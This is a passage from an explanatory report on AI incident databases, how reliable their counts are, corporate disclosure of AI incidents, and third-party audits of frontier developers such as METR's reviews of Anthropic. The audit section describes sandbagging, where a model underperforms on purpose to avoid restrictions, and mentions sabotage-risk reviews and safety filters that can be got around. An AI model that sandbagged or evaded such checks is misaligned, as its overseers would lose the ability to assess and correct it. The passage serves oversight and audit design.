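In 2023, AIID editors began tagging reports that contain a response to an incident, which they defined as an official public statement by the developer or deployer. They did this partly because they hoped to learn what had gone wrong. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka read the reports and found that only five met the editors' definition.

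One of the five reports was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another was by the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn much from it. The remaining tagged reports mostly described how victims and politicians reacted, or quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, often by blaming someone else.

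Among the tagged incidents, responses were more common when nobody could identify the developer or the deployer than when one organisation had filled both roles. Incidents with a single organisation in both roles made up 45 percent of all incidents, but only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents in which neither could be identified made up 9 percent of the database and 29 percent of those with a response. Most of the unidentified cases involved deepfakes.

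The Westfield case helps explain the high response rate for deepfakes. Parents organised meetings and pressed the school to act. A 14-year-old student who said she was among the victims started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey promised new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. People demanded action from the school and legislators partly because the law offered victims so little recourse. The response rate therefore mostly measures public pressure, and it is based on about 14 incidents.

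Richards, Benn and Zilka also suspect that companies take organisations more seriously than individual users. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with a blog post, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. The pattern is plausible but based on very few cases. Government uses of AI drew surprisingly little response, even when they led to wrongful arrests. One exception was Detroit, where police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

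In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) examined 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract what anyone had reportedly done after each incident and to assign each entry up to five of 32 types of response. Most of the types came from an existing MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk. The researchers added nine, including court action, compensation and denial, because the taxonomy did not treat these as separate categories.

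The model found responses in 6,902 entries. In the AIID alone, it found them in 1,136 of 1,200 entries, or 95 percent, whereas editors had tagged responses for only 5 percent of incidents. Most of the difference probably comes from how each group defined a response. Popchanovska and colleagues counted lawsuits, police inquiries and promises to do better, by anyone involved, while the AIID's editors had set out to collect statements from those responsible.

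The researchers classified 6,893 of the entries. The shares vary by database:

- investigations appear in 30 to 43 percent of entries;
- legal, regulatory or law enforcement action appears in 34 to 45 percent;
- restrictions on a system, such as disabling a feature, appear in 20 to 25 percent;
- compensation or other financial and commercial measures appear in 13 to 16 percent;
- denial or avoidance appears in 3 to 4 percent.

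One incident can lead to several responses. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after fixing several of the problems, but said it believed it had complied with the law.

The figure for investigations may well include police investigations of the people involved. The category was meant for inquiries into the causes of an incident, but the sorting instructions gave the model only the category names. The shares also reflect what journalists can see. Lawsuits are public, but a company can fix a model without telling anyone, and a company's silence rarely gives newspapers anything to report. Denial and avoidance are therefore probably more common than 3 to 4 percent. The researchers also did not check whether companies kept their promises.

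Even so, the two studies are fairly consistent. People react to AI incidents, but much of the visible reaction comes from courts, regulators and the police, and developers seldom volunteer an explanation.

### Checking what companies disclose

American companies increasingly warn investors about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic. Researchers can compare them with incident databases, which are compiled outside the companies.

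Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked whether companies tell investors about incidents that have already happened. They matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of them. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident. (Companies file current reports to announce important events between the regular ones.)

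Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent. For three more, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278, they discussed only a general risk involving a similar technology or a similar kind of harm, and 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. The researchers found nothing relevant for the other 22.

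The incidents that companies did disclose had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or its 57 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

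The low count does not seem to result from a careless search. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed. The boundary between categories is less certain. A second coder disagreed with all three of the "legal consequence" classifications, and a later review moved one of them to a higher category, which would raise the number of identified incidents from four to five, still close to zero.

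The companies did not necessarily break the law. They must disclose material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, but a chatbot's false statement about one person seldom matters to Alphabet's finances. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors during the period.

For each of their 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the harm began, and whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. They distinguished 24 types of risk, so a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would not count as a warning about damage to the news media.

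Companies disclosed the relevant risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases (44 percent), only afterwards in 99 (5 percent), and at neither point in 950 (50 percent). In the other seven cases, they dropped an earlier warning.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet's filings before and after the changes contained no matching risk.

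Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms when someone can make them pay. This would explain the Turkish case, since a public that loses some of its independent press usually has no claim for damages. It does not explain why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, even though many of these involved injured workers or products that failed their users. Tesla had done so before 93 percent of its incidents. The researchers suggest that a single failure may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Amazon.

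Companies' warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But after an incident, companies mostly left the passage on that risk unchanged or revised it only in general terms. They reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) themselves, which is close to the share Chincholikar and Chawla found. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use AIID records and the same few companies dominate each sample.

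Securities filings also leave out many important companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which the sample excludes because it is private, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

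## How far can incident counts be trusted?

An incident count is the product of three numbers:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded*

An incident count is the product of three quantities: exposure, harm per use and the recorded share. Exposure is how much people use an AI system, measured in opportunities for harm such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per use is how often that use causes harm. The recorded share is the proportion of harms that people notice, publicise and get past a database's editors or filters. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has become more dangerous needs harm per use, which can't be worked out from the count alone.

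Recorded incidents can increase while the rate of harm falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that a database has 200 incidents for one year and 400 for the next, while AI use grows from one million uses to three million. If the database records 20 percent of harms in both years, there were 1,000 harms in the first year and 2,000 in the second. Harm per thousand uses fell by a third, from 1 to about 0.67.

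If journalists lost interest and the recorded share dropped to 10 percent in the second year, the same 400 records would represent 4,000 harms, and harm per use would have risen by a third. We can't tell from the count alone which of the two cases is true. The AIID's count rose 55 percent between 2024 and 2025, but harm per use could still have fallen if use grew by more than 55 percent and the recorded share held steady.

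### Finding the missing denominator

Companies seldom publish how much people use each system, so researchers have to estimate exposure from whatever is public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by AIID creator McGregor, describes a way to do this. The analyst first writes down who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as harm, and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and compares how fast each grew.

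A trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. Analysts are supposed to leave the trend unclassified if they can't estimate one of these quantities to within a factor of a hundred.

Incident counts are most trustworthy for driverless cars, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

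The mileage estimates are rough. For 2025, the researchers extrapolated from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Either figure alone would give a crash rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, both below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell seems fairly safe.

Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm is much weaker. They estimate that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from 60 to 33 percent.

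These numbers rest largely on figures OpenAI has published about ChatGPT, such as the roughly 0.15 percent of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied these figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently. When they simulated the uncertainty, the probability of "mitigating" was only 59 percent.

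They declined to classify three other harms: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. The latest survey of how many American cities' police use facial recognition dates from 2020. The problem is worse for deliberate harms, because scammers and hackers don't publish their failed attempts.

### What never reaches a database

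Mengesha and colleagues describe the recorded share as the result of six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who reports it. A contributor or a program then has to pick up the report, and it has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 70 percent of harms passed each filter (again an invented figure), only 12 percent would reach the database.

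A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in America easily passes all six. In a country whose press is not in English, a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes may harm far more people without anyone noticing the pattern.

Surveys from 2005 to 2017, cited by the US Federal Trade Commission, suggest that only about 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Far fewer cases become news stories, so AI incident databases probably record a much smaller share of AI scams.

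Press interest also changes over time, and it does not always track the danger. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation accident records, cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while those accidents became rarer. Anyone judging air safety by press coverage would have missed much of the improvement.

News coverage could bias counts of AI incidents in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that the AIID receives more reports when AI is in the news, which makes harm appear to grow along with use. But as AI becomes routine, each incident may get less coverage, which would lower the count. The paper suggests that this second effect is stronger, but only as a suspicion.

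The AIID also depends on a fairly small group of readers for submissions. Of the 5,866 it had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom apparently submitted articles they happened to come across. The annual count could fall just because a few busy contributors lost interest.

Language and region matter for the same reason, as Atherton's search of Balkan sites for missed incidents showed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that the three databases it used, the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, rely mostly on English-language sources. It warns against reading its figures as global. None of its incidents includes a child's own account, because each was reported through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

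Slow harms are the hardest to capture. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a single event that a newspaper could report. Companies' internal monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

### One event with many records, and many events in one

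Duplicates inflate counts. AIM can count a death, the family's lawsuit and a later magazine feature as three incidents because of its four-day window. Its filters also let through what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, such as an article about the general risk that chatbots encourage self-harm.

Duplicates and composite narratives can greatly inflate incident counts. The researchers searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composites, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

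The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its records are not uniform either. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were about individual people, three were safety tests and three were composites. One of the composites drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many harms the 12 records represented. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two of the composites.

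Deepfake investment scams show the same problem. The AIID had 13 matching records for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind them was between 13 and 1,101 in 2024, and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. These ranges are too wide to be useful estimates, but they show that the number of records is a poor guide to the number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore want anyone counting from the AIID or AIM to check how each was built. Their advice, together with the rules in their own software, comes to five checks:

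- whether the database includes near misses or hazards along with actual harm;
- whether later articles have split one event into several records;
- whether any records describe a trend, or a cluster of events, instead of a single one;
- whether at least three months have passed since the end of the period, so that late reports can arrive;
- whether each period has at least three full matches, without which the software reports no trend.

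By the last rule, the AIID alone can't show a trend in chatbot self-harm, because it had only two matches for 2024.

When Allmendinger and colleagues combined three incident databases, they told their model to keep records separate if it was unsure whether they described the same incident, reasoning that a leftover duplicate does less damage than a wrong merge that erases an incident. This is sensible for studying individual cases, but it makes the total somewhat too high.

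### Deciding whether AI was involved

Counting AI incidents also requires deciding which harms involved AI. Paeth and colleagues note that the answer can depend on facts nobody can recover, for example because the operator kept no logs or an attacker destroyed them. They expect some of this uncertainty to remain even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

FBI figures show how much a count can depend on what qualifies as AI-related. The bureau received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Roughly 4,400 mentioned AI, but about 62,000, or 14 times as many, concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. A researcher could defend either number as a rough count of AI-related complaints.

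People who read the same record also disagree about what it describes. Mengesha and colleagues had human raters judge whether AIID incidents matched a precise description of a harm. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of raters averaged 0.56 for injuries involving driverless cars and 0.68 for harmful chatbot responses, which is moderate to good agreement. Two careful analysts could easily get different totals from the same database.

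The language model agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only three people rated one topic and four the other, and the model did only one run. The model also did worse than its average on the narrower question of whether the specified injury or damage had occurred, where its agreement with the humans was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the humans themselves.

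Changes in the labels can also create false trends. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such a taxonomy would now put most incidents under "other".

### How two trackers represent harm to workers

Labels matter most for counting a particular kind of harm. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether policymakers could use AIM and the AIID to learn how AI affects workers, focusing on the United States.

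Ledford searched AIM for American incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 that were labeled as affecting workers, and found 600, covered by 6,744 news reports. The label was very broad, applying both to people whose jobs AI was changing and to engineers under pressure to build AI systems. AIM classified 35 percent of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25 percent in the database as a whole. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70 percent.

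Many of the worker incidents in AIM came from the entertainment industry. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the press covered the strikes heavily. A policymaker who ranked industries by AIM's count might conclude that AI endangered actors more than warehouse staff. But the ranking may mostly reflect what newspapers choose to cover.

The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of its reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". The searches found about 126 of the database's 721 incidents. After reading the matching reports, Ledford judged that 57 of them involved actual harm or risk to people at work.

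The choice of search term made a large difference:

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Share of the 57 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 11% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 37% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 39% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 19% |

Searching for "scheduling" returned only relevant incidents, all about software that manages shifts, but missed nearly nine-tenths of the 57. Searching for "hiring" found more of them, but over half of the results were about something else, such as staffing at AI companies. The true count is probably higher than 57, because the searches missed any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms.

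The total also depends on what counts as work. Ledford counted the use of a performer's likeness as a labour issue but left out errors in unemployment benefits, and someone else could reasonably do the reverse. News reports also make counting harder, because journalists can present the same event in different ways. Some articles about Amazon's discarded recruiting software blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly suggested that it had outperformed human judgement.

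Ledford asked whether the trackers describe risks to workers reliably and in enough detail to support comprehensive policy, and concluded that they do not. That seems right for counts and for comparisons between industries, but less clearly right for AIM today, because Ledford collected the data three months before the OECD introduced its current process. The 57 cases can still be useful. For example, a labour ministry drafting rules on shift-planning software would learn something from the six about scheduling.

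### Estimating what two lists have missed

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they count cases of a disease from incomplete registers. One of their methods, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both.

Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. (These figures are invented.) The first database therefore contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all incidents, the total must be 300 divided by 0.3, which is 1,000. The general formula is:

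*estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists*

Together the two databases hold 440 different incidents, so about 560 would be missing from both.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. AI incident databases do not meet this condition. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources, and *From Incidents to Insights* reports that the AIID and AIAAIC draw mainly on news and trade media.

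Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but newspapers covered only 400 of them. One database picks up 300 of the 400, and the other independently picks up 200. About 150 incidents will then be on both lists, and the formula gives 300 × 200 ÷ 150, or 400, which is the number the newspapers covered. The other 600 had no chance of appearing on either list, so the method can't detect them. In practice the estimate may be lower still, because both databases are likely to pick up the sensational stories and miss the dull ones.

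In the extreme case, comparing the AIID with the MIT tracker built on it would show complete overlap and give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

Poor matching causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If researchers missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example because the databases described them differently, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. A researcher using AIM would have to remove its duplicates and match its events to the other list before trusting the result. A better second list would come from sources other than the press, such as insurance claims, hospital records or the crash reports that driverless car companies have to file.

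### Whether the count is at least a minimum

An incomplete incident database still sets a lower limit on how often a harm has occurred. If it contains 50 genuine cases, at least 50 occurred. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because under-reporting is so widespread.

The reliability of an incident count depends on how many of its records are genuine. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented citations in a lawyer's brief in State v. Smith. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not establish where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reported that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence had nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents.

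The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish where false citations came from. Its entry even described the lawyer's denial correctly. According to Newsroom America, Axis's screening includes an automated check that must produce an exact quotation from the court's document. A quotation proves that the words appear in the document, but someone still has to judge whether they support the label. It isn't known whether software or an editor made the mistake here.

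AI may still have invented the citations in State v. Smith, since the lawyer's denial proves little. But a minimum count should include only cases with positive evidence, so this one should be excluded, which leaves at most 47. That error is minor. Reporting the 77 AIM matches on chatbots and self-harm as "at least 77 cases" would have been a much larger error, because only three distinct cases remained after checking. AIID totals need similar care, since the database accepts allegations and near misses as well as proven harm.

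An incident count can also be correct as a minimum and still be nearly useless. For example, three or six documented cases of self-harm involving chatbots give almost no basis for judging whether the estimate of 4 million bad responses is realistic.

### Which conclusions survive

One record can still prove that a kind of harm occurs, if the reader has traced it to a source that establishes both the harm and AI's part in it. Removing State v. Smith does not weaken the case that chatbots invent citations, because other lawyers have admitted using citations that chatbots invented. Removing the only record of a kind of harm would matter a great deal.

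An incident count can also be defended as a minimum once someone has read the records and removed duplicates, trend stories, near misses and cases without evidence of AI involvement. This is feasible for 50 records on one topic, but it would take a large team for the thousands in AIM, so AIM's headline total should not be used as a minimum.

Claims that AI is becoming more or less dangerous require a measure of how much it is used and some reason to think the share of incidents that get recorded has stayed the same. Both are available for the driverless car figures, at least roughly. Most counts based on news lack both, so the AIID's 55 percent increase is not enough for a government to conclude that the danger is rising.

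Ranking companies, countries or industries by incident count requires the same information about each one. Alphabet appears in more incidents than OpenAI, but it also has far more products, and nobody has worked out an incident rate for either. A search that returns no incidents doesn't support any conclusion about safety, especially in places the English-language press seldom covers.

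## How is a third-party audit carried out, and what have such audits found?

Auditors can examine some of what incident databases miss. For example, an AI agent that misbehaves inside the company that built it rarely makes the news, but an auditor with access to the company's records may find out about it.

In one recent assessment, the independent evaluator METR examined a section of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the risks of its models. The section estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's public version described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR published its results in November.

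### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of the report and the models that Anthropic had on July 15.

A full audit of a frontier developer would cover much more. Brundage and colleagues propose that it cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They compared this list with the 300 most recent incidents in the AIID. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. Incident databases also record slow harms poorly, so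 using both methods would not fill that gap.

The auditor then needs a standard to judge the company against. METR judged Anthropic against its statement about a factor of two and an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. Other auditors can use laws, industry standards or a company's published policies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. They also warn against checking only a company's claims about itself, because a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" before a release would pass easily.

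They recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor could change the pass mark afterwards to spare the company or to report something dramatic.

Auditors usually have to negotiate access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's researchers had much less material for a review of another section, published two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

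Once access is settled, auditors run their own tests, repeat some of the company's, read records and interview staff. Test results can be misleading if the company trained its model on the test questions, deliberately or not, or if the version tested differs from the one customers use. A model may also perform badly on purpose when a good score would lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive text among private test questions so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them.

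In the Anthropic case, some of the most useful evidence was in the private report, which Brinsa describes as less certain than the public version. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

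The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably assume the figure is well below 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. A review can therefore support a company's main conclusion and still find that its public account was too reassuring.

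The company normally sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues think the company should be able to correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to the findings, and that the final record should include its objections where appropriate. If the company and the auditor can't agree, an arbitrator could decide.

In practice, Anthropic has had more power than that. It could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November work, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published alongside the review, discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence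 METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silent redaction. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the speed. But outsiders can't check how they reached this judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

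Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The report should state its scope, level of confidence, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

Voluntary arrangements leave out follow-up more easily than any other step. METR had already reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how people at the company used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the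 section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

In its November review of the August report, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion about risk and had far more material to judge it by than in its earlier review. The two reviews show the value of having the same auditor return to the same question, but they covered different reports, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to METR's criticism.

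Audit findings also go out of date. An auditor might approve a chatbot, and the company might connect it to customers' email the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when these change. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour for changes in between.

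### What each form of access can answer

Suppose a company says its chatbot won't help anyone write emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. How an auditor can test this claim depends on what access they have.

An auditor with access only to the public product can do only what a customer could, such as disguising the request as a scene in a novel. If the chatbot writes the email, the claim is false, but even after a hundred refusals the auditor doesn't know why it refused or whether another attempt would work. Most outside evaluators still had only this level of access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

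An auditor with access through a programming interface can send thousands of requests automatically. Many companies sell this access too, but they can give an auditor extra options, such as several versions of the model and the ability to switch off safety filters. If the model writes convincing scam emails once the filter is off, the company's claim depends entirely on the filter. The auditor would then want to know how easily someone could get around the filter and whether every product uses it.

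Auditors call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. With gray-box access, they also see some of what happens in between, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. These probabilities could reveal that the model came very close to answering a request it refused.

White-box access includes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so an auditor can retrain a copy on a few examples and see whether it starts writing scam emails. If it does so after very little training, the company probably taught the model to refuse to write them without removing its ability to write them. This would matter if someone stole the model, because the thief could retrain it the same way.

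An auditor needs access to documents and staff to learn how the company makes decisions, because none of these tests would show that. A release checklist can show whether the tests came before the launch, and a message thread can show that a manager overruled the people who ran them. Records of computing power use can point to models nobody mentioned. Interviews help because a written policy may describe something that staff never do.

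Auditors therefore need both a model's internals and the company's documents to judge whether the whole company is safe. They could miss a serious management failure if they don't see the documents, or might approve a filter that doesn't work if documents are all they see.

Companies have good reasons to limit access, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or using its computers. The non-profit OpenMined has also tested software that lets an auditor run an evaluation without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions. The tests, with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, used only small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

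In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, which is more than most companies give outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to study the material and report their conclusions. The company says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

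### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit can give. Two companies can both say they have passed an outside audit even if one auditor spent three weeks with a single model and the other spent a year inside the company. The level does not measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

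| Level | Length of work | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks | Versions of one system through an interface; selected documents; written statements from the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Gray-box access to key systems; internal safety records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
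| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very rough, and the dates for the two highest levels assumed that major investment would begin soon.

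To see what each level adds, suppose a company says it tests every large model for hacking skills before anyone, including its own staff, uses it.

At AAL-1, auditors could run their own hacking tests on one model and compare the results with the company's. They could also read the testing policy and ask senior staff whether the company follows it. They would notice if the policy didn't mention models for internal use, but they would have to take the company's word that it had tested its other models, or that there were no others. At most, they could honestly report that they found no problem with the model they examined.

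METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging something important was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Brundage and colleagues concede that this sort of engagement would not qualify as an audit in some other fields.

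At AAL-2, auditors would rely much less on the company's word. They could repeat a sample of the hacking tests and compare the dates in the test logs with the dates staff received each model. If engineers started using a model on Monday but the tests didn't finish until Thursday, the claim would be false. Auditors at this level can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they sample, but they could still miss a model the company kept out of its records.

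At AAL-3, auditors would probably find a model that the company had left off its list, because they would account for all the company's computing power and match each large training run to a listed model. The company would have to explain a month of heavy computing with no corresponding model. It could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may try that. Several teams with no shared tools would arrive without notice, check the records independently and inspect the chips for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for revealing computing power the company had hidden. Even then, someone might have compromised the chips before the company bought them. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

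AAL-2 is probably the most important step for policymakers in the near future, because it replaces the company's statements with direct evidence and can be done with existing technology. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including access to extensive internal data, but it addressed one question rather than the company's practices as a whole.

### How much outside scrutiny is enough?

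AI developers tend to describe a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, sets out three possible functions for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

A third-party audit can serve three functions. The first is to confirm the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test whose result was close to a danger threshold, check whether a test meant to measure bioweapons skills instead measures general knowledge of microbiology, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision to release the model. The second is to test the model with different methods, for example by trying to break its safeguards as a criminal would. The third is to add expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

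The Forum reports that assessors who repeat tests often find mistakes in the original test, or discover that a small change in wording alters the model's answers. But results also vary by chance, and repeating a test exactly may require details that the company wants to keep secret.

The Forum argues that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. For a model far from any danger threshold, it thinks confirming selected results may be enough.

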